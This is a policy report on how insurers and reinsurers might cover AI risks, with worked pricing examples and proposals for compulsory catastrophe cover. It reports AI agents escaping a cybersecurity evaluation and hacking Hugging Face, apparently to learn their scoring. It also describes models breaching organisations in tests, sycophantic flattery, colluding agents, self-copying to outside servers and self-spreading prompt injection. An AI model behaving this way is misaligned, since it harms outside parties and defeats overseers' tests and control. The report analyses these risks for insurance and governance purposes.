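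Public information about AI exclusions in reinsurance treaties is mostly prediction. The law firm DAC Beachcroft told Reinsurance News that insurers would check whether their treaties cover the AI risks they have expressly accepted, and that reinsurers might try to exclude those risks or attach conditions. Lloyd's Market Association's *International Casualty Reinsurance Committee* records that a panel of reinsurers heard a report on AI loss scenarios in November 2025. This is evidence that reinsurers were paying attention to AI losses, but it doesn't show what terms anyone offered afterwards.

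If neither an insurer's policies nor its treaty mentions AI, the reinsurer is providing silent cover too. Under the doctrine described earlier, the reinsurer would normally have to accept the insurer's reasonable decision to pay an AI claim. If only the treaty excluded AI, the insurer would have to bear that claim itself. An insurer that sells a $25m AI policy and cedes 80% of it by quota share can lose up to $5m. If the reinsurer excluded AI at the next renewal, the insurer could lose the full $25m on a new policy with the same terms. It would probably reduce the limit, find another reinsurer or stop selling the policy.

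Many treaties renew on 1 January 2027. Howden Re expects a growing number of insurers to exclude generative AI and AI agents from general liability policies at about that time, but its forecast covers the policies insurers sell and gives no treaty terms. Reinsurers may struggle to demand much while they are competing on price, as in cyber. Catastrophe reinsurers faced price cuts of more than 10% for January (Green, 2026, *Reinsurers face 10%+ cuts on Jan. 1*). Natural disasters dominate that market, so the cuts are only indirect evidence about AI, but liability insurance prices have also been softening.

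### What frontier developers carry

Frontier developers disclose little about their insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks with help from Aon, though one person familiar with the policy put the amount much lower. According to the same report, OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself and had discussed creating a captive insurer. Anthropic was using some of its own funds towards a $1.5bn copyright settlement with authors, an amount five times the higher figure for OpenAI's cover.

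Howden Re reports that AI developers have been hiring experienced risk managers, and that those with large balance sheets could build captives rather than wait for insurers. It names no developer that has done so. A developer that insured itself would still pay for small losses, which would give it a reason to prevent them, but no outsider would inspect its safety practices as a condition of cover. If the captive held only the developer's own money, it would also add nothing to what victims could recover.

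Apollo's ibott syndicate at Lloyd's now sells general and product liability insurance designed for AI developers, and a separate product for companies that use AI. The developer policy is the most direct way a Lloyd's insurer and its reinsurers could influence a frontier developer, but Howden Re does not give the policy's limit or safety conditions.

Developers may not yet feel much need for more insurance. In early cases, courts and tribunals have tended to hold the user of an AI system responsible. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had invented, and a Georgia court dismissed a defamation claim against OpenAI over false statements by ChatGPT. According to a report by the broker Gallagher Re, developers' contracts often cap what they owe to business customers, which leaves those customers exposed to claims from others. In the EU, however, injured people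 may be able to claim against an AI developer more easily from 9 December 2026, when the new Product Liability Directive will treat software, including AI, as a product.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as an insurance claim

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation would be scored. Nobody reported damage, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, so the losses below are hypothetical.

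Suppose the intrusion cost Hugging Face $50m in repairs, investigation, lost income and customers' claims, and that it had a cyber policy with a $30m limit. Leaving aside its retention, Hugging Face would collect $30m from its insurer and could sue OpenAI for the other $20m. Its insurer could then try to recover the $30m from OpenAI, a right called subrogation. If OpenAI were liable for everything, OpenAI and its insurers would bear the whole $50m.

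Whether Hugging Face's insurer would have to pay depends on how the policy defines an attack. If the policy covers any unauthorised access, Hugging Face has a strong claim, because it never gave the agents permission to enter. If the policy requires access by a "person" or "third party", the insurer might object that an AI agent is neither. Hugging Face could reply that OpenAI was the third party and the agents were its tools. A requirement of malicious intent would be harder for Hugging Face to meet, since OpenAI did not mean to attack it and a court may be unwilling to attribute malice to software.

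OpenAI's side is harder. Its policies are not public, so the table shows how the usual types might respond.

| Policy | Why it might pay | Where cover might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber liability | OpenAI's systems harmed another company | No outsider had breached OpenAI's network |
| Technology errors and omissions, for products or services that fail | The agents did something OpenAI did not intend | They were in an internal test, not serving a customer |
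| General liability | An outsider claims damages | Lost data often does not count as property damage, and CG 40 47 could exclude the claim |
| Directors and officers | Investors sue over poor containment | An exclusion like Berkley's would apply, and the policy would not pay Hugging Face's own claim |
| AI agent policy | An agent failed | It may cover only agents in commercial use, and limits are low |

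Liability policies usually exclude harm the policyholder intended, so an insurer might also point out that OpenAI deliberately gave its agents a hacking task. OpenAI would answer that it intended the agents to attack only test systems. The outcome might then depend on how likely an escape was and what OpenAI knew about that risk, which an insurer would also want to know before selling the policy.

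The victim of a rogue agent may therefore have clearer cover than the company that runs it. In an example from Reuters, a company lets an agent into its network to repair security flaws, and the agent exploits one of them and exposes confidential data. Because there is no hacker and the company had authorised the agent's access, a policy written for break-ins may not pay.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software published by one model ran on 15 systems. If such software did serious damage, each affected owner would claim under its own policy, and the insurers and their reinsurers would have to decide whether all the claims came from one event.

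Cyber insurers have mostly responded by clarifying their policies. Reuters found that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy language in August. QBE said it would continue to cover conventional cyber incidents that involve AI, which it called "a risk amplifier". Beazley said it was developing new cover. A Verisk executive described discussions of two narrower exclusions, one for a failure that hits many organisations through the same AI model and another for an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision. If insurers adopted these exclusions, they would still cover familiar attacks that use AI, but not two of the losses most particular to it.

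### Whether exclusions lead companies to priced cover

The optimistic view of exclusions draws on the history of cyber insurance. When a general policy covers AI without mentioning it, the insurer charges careful and careless users the same price, and neither has much reason to buy a separate policy. An exclusion shows companies that they aren't covered, so they look for AI cover, and a specialist insurer can ask about their safeguards before setting a price. Verisk's Joe Lam also warns that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse to insure some businesses at all. Howden Re expects the January 2027 exclusions to increase demand for defined AI cover.

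Stand-alone AI cover is still much smaller than the cover companies could lose to exclusions. If a company has $100m of liability insurance and every layer excludes AI, buying Armilla's full $25m limit would leave it with $75m less AI cover than before. One industry executive told Insurance Insider that stand-alone AI policies might bring in $1bn of premium by 2029, compared with more than $15bn for cyber insurance today. Some customers may not notice the gap until they make a claim, because the exclusion is one more page in a renewed policy.

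Broad exclusions could also remove cover for losses that have little to do with AI. Bloomberg Government's *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* warns that an insurer might refuse a claim over professional services only because the policyholder used AI to write its marketing material. A specialist AI policy might not cover that claim either, since no model had failed. Marsh Risk's chief executive, Nick Studer, argues that insurers often cannot separate AI from the other causes of a loss, and that trying to do so would create disputes.

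Ordinary US policies exclude nuclear accidents too, but reactor operators must insure against them separately. Companies whose policies exclude AI have no equivalent duty. A wealthy company that loses its cover still has a reason to be careful, perhaps a stronger one, because it will pay for its own accidents, but a small company may go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid.

Exclusions are more likely to improve safety if companies can get them removed by showing what they do to prevent harm. The Insuraviews presenters expect some insurers to use blanket exclusions and others to restore cover for AI use that a company discloses and an auditor can check. Blanket exclusions do not reward prevention, because a company loses cover no matter how thoroughly it tests its AI.

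## Measuring and pricing AI failures that hit many policyholders at once

Insurers keep AI policies small partly because they can't tell how much they would lose if one failure hit many policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues think a large company could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030, compared with the $50m that the largest specialist products offer now. Insurers and reinsurers would first have to learn to measure these shared losses.

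### Where shared losses come from

The most obvious shared cause is a mistake by a model provider. Trout and colleagues give the three largest providers an 80% share, but they describe it as a share of deployments in one passage and of the enterprise market for model access in another. A reinsurer needs to know what share of its own policies depends on each provider, which neither version shows. A bank that pays heavily for a model to summarise memos adds more to the provider's market share than a small payments company whose agent moves customers' money, but the payments company may be more likely to make a large claim.

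Providers can cause losses without going offline. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. A provider may also retire a model, which forces its customers onto a replacement whose mistakes they have not studied. Even a model that works as intended can raise other companies' risk. Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system, so attackers with a similar model would endanger companies that had never used AI.

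A backup model provider helps an application developer during an outage. It helps less when the main provider's model keeps running but gives wrong answers, because nothing prompts the developer to switch. Agents often fail this way, making plausible mistakes while appearing to work normally.

Companies that use different models may still share other suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on. Researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data through any agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports industry estimates of $5bn to $15bn in losses from a November 2025 outage at one major technology provider, though the estimates do not show how much of that insurers paid.

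Some weaknesses affect the technology as a whole. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an AI system that reads them obeys. Researchers have demonstrated injections that copy themselves from one agent to another, and have found flaws in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. So far, Trout and colleagues report only demonstrations of such attacks and no large loss.

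Agents can also cause losses by interacting, even if each would be safe alone. They may fail to coordinate, pursue conflicting goals or collude against their users. In one experiment, two agents each recognised the same scam but then relied on each other's agreement instead of checking. In an early real case in 2023, users persuaded Microsoft's Bing chatbot to play an evil character and posted the results online, where the chatbot found them and slipped into the character more easily. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full time.

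A court ruling that extends liability affects even companies that share no technology. If an insurer agreed to cover any harm that happened in a given year, a new ruling could also increase what it owes for several past years, and it can no longer change the premiums for those years. Neither a backup provider nor a software update would reduce that loss.

### From a scenario to a loss curve

Trout and colleagues want risk-modelling firms such as Verisk and academic groups such as the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to build AI catastrophe models. They say each scenario should include a definition of the event, the ways losses would spread, and the loss insurers should expect once in 100 or 250 years. They do not build a model themselves, but the steps for building one would resemble those in cyber insurance.

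A reinsurer would start with a scenario, such as a faulty model update, and count the exposed policies. It would then estimate the share of those policyholders who would claim and the average claim after deductibles and policy limits. Multiplying these three numbers gives the total loss for that scenario. After repeating this for many scenarios and giving each a yearly probability, the reinsurer can draw an exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing at least a given amount in a year.

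The figures below are invented. They describe a reinsurer that carries all the losses on 10,000 policies, each with a $5m limit. For simplicity, at most one scenario occurs in a year.

| Scenario | Yearly chance | Exposed policies | Share with a claim | Average claim | Total loss | Chance of losing at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider outage | 5% | 3,000 | 20% | $0.1m | $60m | 8.5% |
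| Faulty model update | 2% | 3,000 | 10% | $1m | $300m | 3.5% |
| Self-spreading prompt injection | 1% | 6,000 | 5% | $2m | $600m | 1.5% |
| Court ruling | 0.5% | 8,000 | 5% | $3m | $1.2bn | 0.5% |

The last two columns form the exceedance curve. The average loss is $21m a year, or $2,100 per policy. The reinsurer needs $1.2bn of capital to survive a 1-in-200 year. If that capital costs 8% a year, the reinsurer must collect another $9,600 per policy, which is about four-fifths of the $11,700 total charge. A reinsurer that also covered earthquakes and storms could charge less.

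The result depends heavily on estimates that nobody can yet make with confidence. If 50% of the companies exposed to the faulty update had claims, instead of 10%, the update would cost $1.5bn, and the one-in-50-year loss would rise from $300m to that amount.

Insurers could count the exposed policies by asking customers which models, cloud services and tools they use, but Trout and colleagues say nobody tracks this systematically. Estimating the share of those policies that would have a claim is harder. One possible method is chaos testing, in which engineers corrupt one agent's output and see whether the error spreads through the rest of the system. The test would have to include agents from different companies to show how a failure spreads between policyholders.

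Governments could encourage insurers to start estimating their losses from AI failures that hit many policyholders at once. Each year the Federal Insurance Office asks insurers in the US terrorism program to estimate their losses from a particular attack, and Trout and colleagues suggest that the office choose an attack that uses AI. If every insurer worked from the same scenario, reinsurers could compare the estimates.

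### Pricing a policy from tests and usage

Because old claims describe systems that companies have since replaced, Trout and colleagues propose a premium formula that relies more on current tests:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms, severity, probability and exposure, give the expected loss. Severity is the cost of a failure. Insurers can estimate it from past incidents, including those that didn't involve AI, since a chatbot that copies a copyrighted text creates much the same legal claim as an employee who does so. They can also use red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find the worst harm it could do. They can estimate probability from performance evaluations, which simulate the system's ordinary work and count its failures. They can measure exposure from usage data,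 such as the number of requests a company sends to a model. The model's provider could report this data automatically, much as devices in insured vehicles report driving.

In another invented example, an online bank's AI agent handles one million conversations a year. Tests suggest that one conversation in 50,000 leads to a harmful mistake, which costs $2,000 on average. The insurer therefore expects 20 mistakes a year, for a loss of $40,000. It multiplies this by 0.9 for strong safeguards, 1.5 because mistakes in finance are costly, and 1.3 for accumulation. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is $78,000.

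Unlike industry averages, the method can distinguish between two companies that use the same model with different safeguards. A bank that halved its failure rate would halve its premium, provided the insurer repeated the tests. But the safeguards factor counts the same improvement twice if the testers measured the failure rate with the safeguards switched on, because the $40,000 already reflects them.

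A more serious problem is that the accumulation factor scales with each company's expected loss. Suppose a careful company has an expected loss of $10,000 and a careless one $100,000. A 30% loading adds $3,000 to the first premium and $30,000 to the second. But if both companies depend on the same model, its failure could cost the insurer the full limit on each policy. A separate charge based on the policy limit, the provider and the quality of any backup would match that risk better. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that accumulation is the most uncertain part of the price and give no method for calculating it. They think the risk is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but expect it to grow quickly.

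### Whether tests predict losses

Rosanes reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argues that current methods of evaluating AI models are unsuitable for underwriting. Most rely on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that measure what a model can do under controlled conditions, but insurers want to know how models fail, how often, and whether many would fail together. Developers also increasingly shape their models around the benchmarks, which inflates the scores. If developers all aim for the same narrow tests, their models may become more alike and more likely to fail in the same way.

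Trout and colleagues agree that benchmarks are too imprecise for pricing a particular deployment, and prefer testing the complete system under realistic and hostile conditions. Gallagher Re wants similar tests, repeated as developers update their models. These tests should predict ordinary losses better than benchmarks do, but they still have limits.

One limit is sample size. If the bank's agent made no harmful mistakes in 10,000 simulated conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). Over a million real conversations, that rate would produce about 300 mistakes and $600,000 in losses, fifteen times the estimate above. The insurer can run more simulations, but they help only if the simulated customers behave like real ones and the testers recognise harmful answers. Testers also need to run long conversations, because a model that refuses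 a dangerous request at first may comply by the tenth attempt.

Tests reveal less about rare disasters. Red teaming can show that an attack is possible, but not how many criminals will try it. Testing one company's system does not show how many other companies' systems would fail on the same day. Agents may also respond to the test itself, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently did. An agent that learns how testers will score it could earn a good score without being safer.

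Insurers also need access to the models. Gallagher Re gives the example of Mythos, which Anthropic first released only to a vetted group of partners. If independent evaluators cannot test the most capable models, reinsurers will add a charge for their uncertainty, and safe developers will pay it along with dangerous ones. But Anthropic restricted the release for safety, to give defenders time to repair their software. Letting a few trusted evaluators test such a model would serve insurers without a wider release.

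Public incident data cannot yet show how well the tests work. An analysis by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company found that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage more than quadrupled, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The decline is encouraging, but the analysis relies on three yearly figures, counts lawsuits and blocked misuse together, and does not measure the size of losses. Leung and colleagues describe a companion study of 3,054 public incidents that found none caused by model drift, the gradual decline in a model's accuracy as conditions change. Seven insurance products nonetheless cover drift. Drift may cause few losses, or it may go unreported because a slow decline in accuracy rarely makes the news.

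Current tests are probably good enough for identifying careless deployments and for pricing small, frequent losses with a wide margin for error. They are much less useful to a reinsurer pricing a layer that pays only when hundreds of systems fail together.

### Aggregation clauses and failures of the underlying model

A reinsurer's model of a shared failure is reliable only if the contracts make clear which losses count as one. Aggregation clauses set this by combining related claims. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Courts have often looked at how close losses were in time and place, but that test is of little use for software.

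A hypothetical policy pays up to $5m per event above a $1m deductible, with no yearly limit. If an AI agent causes four losses of $3m, the insurer pays $5m if they count as one event and $8m if they count separately. If it causes forty losses of $200,000, the insurer pays $5m if they count as one event and nothing if they count separately, because each is below the deductible. So a broad definition of "event" can help either side. The wording that Trout and colleagues recommend could, for example, state whether similar false outputs count as one event when they all result from the same bad dataset.

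They also recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model, at least for now. This would remove much of the accumulation risk from an ordinary policy, but the insurer would have to show that the model was at fault rather than the customer's own software. A claims adjuster might run the same prompts on the model alone, then check the customer's instructions, the data used to adapt the model and the documents the agent retrieved. Without detailed records, the exclusion would be practically unenforceable. Even with them, the adjuster might not be able to reproduce the failure if the provider has changed the model since the accident.

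A broad version of this exclusion would defeat the purpose of many AI policies. Leung and colleagues found that more AI insurance products cover hallucinations (false outputs that a model presents as fact) than almost any other threat. If an insurer excluded every hallucination that began in the underlying model, customers could lose the cover they mainly wanted. Excluding only failures that affect many companies at once would preserve ordinary claims, but the insurer and its customers would have to agree on how many companies count as "many".

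Either version would also weaken insurance as a way of governing frontier developers, because an insurer that does not pay for a provider's failures has little financial reason to press the provider to prevent them.

### Standards that reinsurers could require

Insurers have helped make a new technology safer before. In 1894, property insurers worried about fires from electrical equipment founded Underwriters Laboratories to test and certify products. The law did not require its mark, but insurers and retailers came to expect it, and electrical codes later adopted many of its standards. In 1996, for example, it issued a standard for devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous sparks in a circuit, and the US electrical code began to require them in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though better wiring and appliances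 may explain part of the fall.

For AI, Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to require minimum controls, consistent policy wording and recognised safety standards. Reinsurers could impose these requirements on many competing insurers at once, so that no insurer would lose customers by acting first. But as in cyber insurance, an insurer may choose a less demanding reinsurer when cover is plentiful.

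Existing standards vary widely in how detailed they are. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention hallucinations and will probably be revised only about every five years. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company updates quarterly, prescribes specific safeguards against hallucinations and requires independent tests. Trout and colleagues, three of whom work for that company, concede that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome than competing standards.

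AIUC-1 also contains no controls for model or cloud providers. A reinsurer that required it could make thousands of businesses use agents more carefully without examining a frontier developer. The requirement might add to accumulation risk if they all installed the same safeguard and an attacker found a way around it. To reduce shared failures directly, reinsurers would need standards for the providers too.

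Reinsurers could also pay for protections that no single company has much reason to build. Trout and colleagues propose firewalls that stop malicious prompts from spreading between companies, and circuit breakers that slow or isolate groups of agents when they behave abnormally, much as stock exchanges halt trading. A company that installed a firewall would pay the full cost, even though the firewall would also protect other companies. A reinsurer that covered all of these companies would gain from every loss the firewall prevented.

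### Who could carry the rest of the loss

Even good models and standards would leave some losses too large for ordinary policies. Leung and colleagues judge the failure of a widely used model against six traditional criteria for an insurable risk. The main obstacles they see are that the losses are not independent and that a premium high enough to cover the worst case would be more than customers would accept. They also call the maximum loss unbounded. That may be true of the harm to society, but policy limits cap the insured losses, at $50bn in the hypothetical portfolio above.

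Their paper compares six ways of dealing with the risk, in the order they expect them to develop. The risk retention group in the third row is a liability insurer that its members own.

| Arrangement | How it would help | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Promises by model providers to pay certain claims | Limits customers' costs, mainly for copyright claims | Providers will not accept open-ended liability for every use of a model |
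| Use of several providers, backed by contract terms | Makes companies less dependent on one model | The second provider may be a backup in name only |
| Captive, risk retention group or mutual | Members keep routine losses and buy reinsurance for larger ones | Members need to have similar risks |
| Reinsurance pool | Shares a provider's failure among many insurers | It is hard to define who should join, and the riskiest have most reason to |
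| Catastrophe bond | Brings in money from investors | No accepted measure of a provider's failure matches insured losses |
| Government backstop | Pays losses too large for private capital | No AI disaster has yet created the political support |

Companies have begun to use the first two because they can arrange them through ordinary contracts, but neither adds money to pay claims. A reinsurance pool would add some, but it would not make the losses independent. If ten reinsurers shared the $1.2bn loss from the court ruling equally, each would pay $120m, but together they would still need $1.2bn. The pool would lower the price only if its members could also use the same capital to support unrelated risks.

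Leung and colleagues expect insurers to begin with separate limits or exclusions for provider failures, while some industries experiment with captives. Reinsurers could then either keep the risk in their ordinary treaties and cap what they pay for each provider's failure, as they might for a named storm, or exclude it and require insurers to buy separate cover. Separate cover would show what the market charges for dependence on each provider, and a provider with a safer model might then win customers because they would be cheaper to insure. But the cover would be expensive because it would concentrate the risk in a few contracts.

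Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50bn, such as a supply-chain failure, and almost none for larger ones. Even $50bn may be optimistic, since all the cyber reinsurance that Howden Re counted worldwide could pay at most $31.2bn, although other types of insurance would share the loss. Above $50bn, their proposals rely mainly on governments and on a mutual through which frontier developers would insure one another, with a small contribution from catastrophe bonds.

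## Compulsory catastrophe insurance and a mutual for frontier developers

A mutual could sell frontier developers the catastrophe cover that ordinary insurers refuse to offer, but few developers have a reason to buy it voluntarily, so Trout wants governments to make it compulsory. His proposal assumes that being insured can lead a company to cause less harm, a claim that insurance scholars have disputed for years.

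### Whether insurance reduces harm

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argued that insurers do much of a regulator's work by assessing dangers, deciding which precautions are worth the cost, and monitoring their customers' behavior. American car insurers, for example, developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and later lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory.

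In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) are sceptical. As Trout reports their argument, an insurer that teaches a customer to prevent accidents may gain nothing, because a competitor can then offer the safer customer a lower price. They also think a deductible should not count as a safety tool of insurance, since it is the uninsured part of the loss. Liability insurers can also save money by helping customers avoid lawsuits instead of accidents. One study of insurance against employees' discrimination claims found that insurers mostly coached employers on how not to get sued.

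Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but disagree mainly about how often and under what conditions. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. Pollution insurance seems to have reduced harm from large accidents such as oil spills, but cover for small, frequent releases seems to have helped little, and sometimes made companies more careless. Even the sceptics accept that mutuals and specialist insurers can be effective, which makes a mutual for AI developers one of the more promising cases.

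Trout turns the dispute into a two-step test. The first step is to identify what, if anything, makes an industry less careful than it should be when uninsured. If nothing does, insurance can only add moral hazard. The second is to determine whether insurers would have the means and the motive to correct the problem, which depends on who the customers are, what kind of risk they bring, who owns the insurer and how much competition it faces.

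Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, says he finished the research before he joined and that the company did not fund it. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research. His main recommendation would not obviously benefit his employer, because it would give one new insurer a monopoly over catastrophe cover and leave the market for smaller AI policies alone. The company could still gain if the new insurer hired it to assess developers.

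### Why frontier developers may take too little care

In 2024 Trout based his case for compulsory insurance partly on the argument that developers are judgment-proof. By 2025 he had concluded, to his surprise, that this was not the main problem. He asked whether developers could pay damages of $20bn, his figure for the most that insurers would cover for one company. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta clearly could and start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic.

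His figures are already out of date. They include annualised revenue of about $2bn for Anthropic, but Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that it had passed $65bn by the end of July. This strengthens his conclusion about $20bn losses. It has less bearing on a $200bn loss, which could still bankrupt most developers, but $20bn of insurance would do little to correct their incentives for a loss that large either.

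Trout worries more about competition. A developer has good commercial reasons to fix faults that customers notice, such as hallucinations, but preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers and takes staff away from the next release. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to be given higher priority. The survey did not measure what developers spend on safety, however, and a few news stories cannot show how much care the whole industry takes.

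Accurate premiums would not solve this problem by themselves. A developer that pays a premium equal to the damages it can expect to owe faces the same choice between safety and speed as before. The insurer also has to take steps such as refusing cover without certain safeguards or paying for research. It can be strict with every developer because it has no stake in which one wins the race. Trout expects this to set a minimum standard of safety, which may still be lower than society would want.

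A struggling company may also worry more about running out of money than about being sued. Evans and Gilpatric (2017) modelled such companies and found that these companies take even less care than one would expect from their limited assets alone. They doubted that insurance would help and preferred to require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout replies that an asset requirement would push weak companies closer to closing, and that insurers can impose safety conditions as well as charge premiums. But a large premium would also drain a weak company's cash, so compulsory insurance could push it closer to closing too.

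Safety research is expensive, and competitors can often copy the results. If a developer spends $100m on a better way to detect dangerous behaviour and four rivals adopt it, the developer pays the whole cost but gets a fifth of the benefit. An insurer that covered all five would gain from every accident the method prevented. It would have less reason to fund entirely new kinds of AI, even safer ones, because they would not reduce claims from the models its customers already sell.

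Developers also share a reputation. After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators realised that one careless company could turn the public against all of them. An AI disaster could do the same to AI developers, and a developer that cut corners would bear only part of the damage. Even well-intentioned developers face the unilateralist's curse. If ten of them judge independently whether a powerful model is safe to release, the most optimistic may release it even if the other nine would not. An insurer that covered them all could collect the others' warnings and make the most optimistic one wait.

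The expectation of a bailout, which causes the charity hazard described earlier, is harder to correct. Insurance would cover some of the costs that taxpayers might otherwise bear, but not those above its limit. It is unclear how much developers count on a bailout, since the public might demand tougher regulation instead.

Finally, the founders of technology start-ups tend to be unusually optimistic, and investors reward them for taking risks. Insurers have as little experience of AI catastrophes as developers do, but they usually charge more when they are uncertain. Compulsory insurance would make even optimistic founders pay that charge every year, before any disaster had happened.

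Trout thinks the case for requiring insurance is strongest for rare catastrophes that harm strangers. One of his examples is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also came from a test. He sees much less reason to require insurance for small failures that harm a developer's own customers, because they can complain or change supplier and companies already sell policies for such losses.

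### A broad mandate and a narrow one

Trout compares two versions of compulsory insurance.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Many developers and companies that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes named in the law |
| Policy limit | About $100m | $2bn or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for infrastructure failure or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
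| Permitted insurers | Almost any, including pure captives | No pure captives, and only insurers with a strong financial rating |

Several insurers would probably compete to sell the cover the broad mandate required. Because the limits would be so low, they could start selling and learn the risk from claims. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and would spend little on prevention because each policy would bring in so little premium. Insurers told Trout that policies above about $100m get far more attention than smaller ones.

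Trout expects the largest companies, such as Google and Microsoft, not to buy from these insurers but to use their pure captives, which insure only their parent company. A captive might satisfy the law, but it couldn't restrain a founder who controlled it or make rivals share the cost of research.

A ban on captives would have to extend to reinsurance. Otherwise a developer could buy its policy from a highly rated insurer that ceded almost all of the risk to the developer's own captive. This arrangement, known as fronting, is common in commercial insurance. The policy would meet the rating requirement, but the insurer would have very little of its own money at stake. A minimum retention for the insurer, or a ban on ceding the risk back to the developer's group, would prevent this.

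The narrow mandate would change much more, because hardly any existing policies cover these catastrophes at such limits. An insurer that might have to pay $2bn would need to study how a disaster could happen and inspect the developer before selling the policy. With only a few customers, it could do this for each one. The policy would still cover only harm for which the developer was legally liable, so Trout thinks the mandate would work best alongside strict liability.

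### What the cover would cost

Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few of them might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of this cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. He expects that developers would find no sellers for cover much above $500m. Aon's Kevin Kalinich similarly thought the industry could absorb $400m to $500m. Both estimates are informal, and Trout doesn't name the insurers.

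| Policy limit | Yearly premium at 6% | Yearly premium at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $300m | $18m | $30m |
| $500m | $30m | $50m |
| $2bn, if the same prices applied | $120m | $200m |

The last row is hypothetical, because Trout does not expect an ordinary market at that size. A price of $200m a year would be only about 0.3% of Anthropic's reported annualised revenue. Cohere's annualised revenue was about $100m in 2025, which is less than the lower price of $120m.

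These prices are high compared with other insurance. Technology companies usually pay 0.3% to 3% of the limit for cover against failures of their products. A site with one nuclear reactor pays about 0.22% of its $500m limit, so AI catastrophe cover would cost roughly 27 to 45 times as much per dollar of cover. Much of the price is probably a charge for capital, as with nuclear premiums. If it reflected only expected claims, a price of 6% would imply a total loss about every 17 years.

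### How a mutual would pay a $2bn claim

If the law required $2bn of cover and nobody sold it, developers would have to stop work or break the law. To avoid this, Trout proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, with the threat of a joint underwriting association if they don't. The association would make ordinary insurers share the risk, as American Nuclear Insurers' members do. Trout prefers a mutual because its members would own it, share the benefits of its safety research and get back any surplus. They could also lend it engineers, who would understand the models better than most insurers' staff.

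Mutuals have promoted safety before. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, give the example of the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. It improved firefighters' equipment and encouraged people to build in brick. Its members had reason to support these measures because their own houses could burn down. AI developers would mostly be insuring against harm to other people, so their mutual would depend more on the law to hold them liable for that harm.

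The mutual would also start with very little money relative to the cover it sold. Suppose five developers each bought $2bn of cover at an annual premium of 8% of the limit. Each would pay $160m a year, for a total of $800m. If we ignore expenses and investment income, the mutual would need two and a half years of premiums without a claim before it could pay one full loss, and twelve and a half years before it could pay all five.

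The members could fill the gap by contributing capital at the start, agreeing to pay more after a loss, or buying reinsurance. If one developer caused a $2bn loss in the first year, the mutual might pay $500m from premiums and collect $500m from reinsurers. It would then charge the five members $200m each for the rest. NEIL, the nuclear operators' mutual, can similarly charge its members after a large loss.

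Two such losses from a shared flaw would be much harder to pay. The mutual would owe $4bn. If the reinsurers counted both losses as one event, they would still pay only $500m, and the members would owe $3bn, or $600m each. If the two developers at fault could not pay, the other three would owe $1bn each.

Trout doesn't specify how the mutual would be reinsured, but the plan's success would probably depend on it. He wants the mandate to accept only insurers with a high rating, such as an A from AM Best. A new mutual with five customers, one type of risk and $10bn of policy limits would struggle to earn that rating with only its own funds. Reinsurers could provide some of the financial strength it lacked, and could then insist on inspections, incident reports or a larger retention. A law requiring $2bn of cover couldn't make foreign reinsurers provide any of it.

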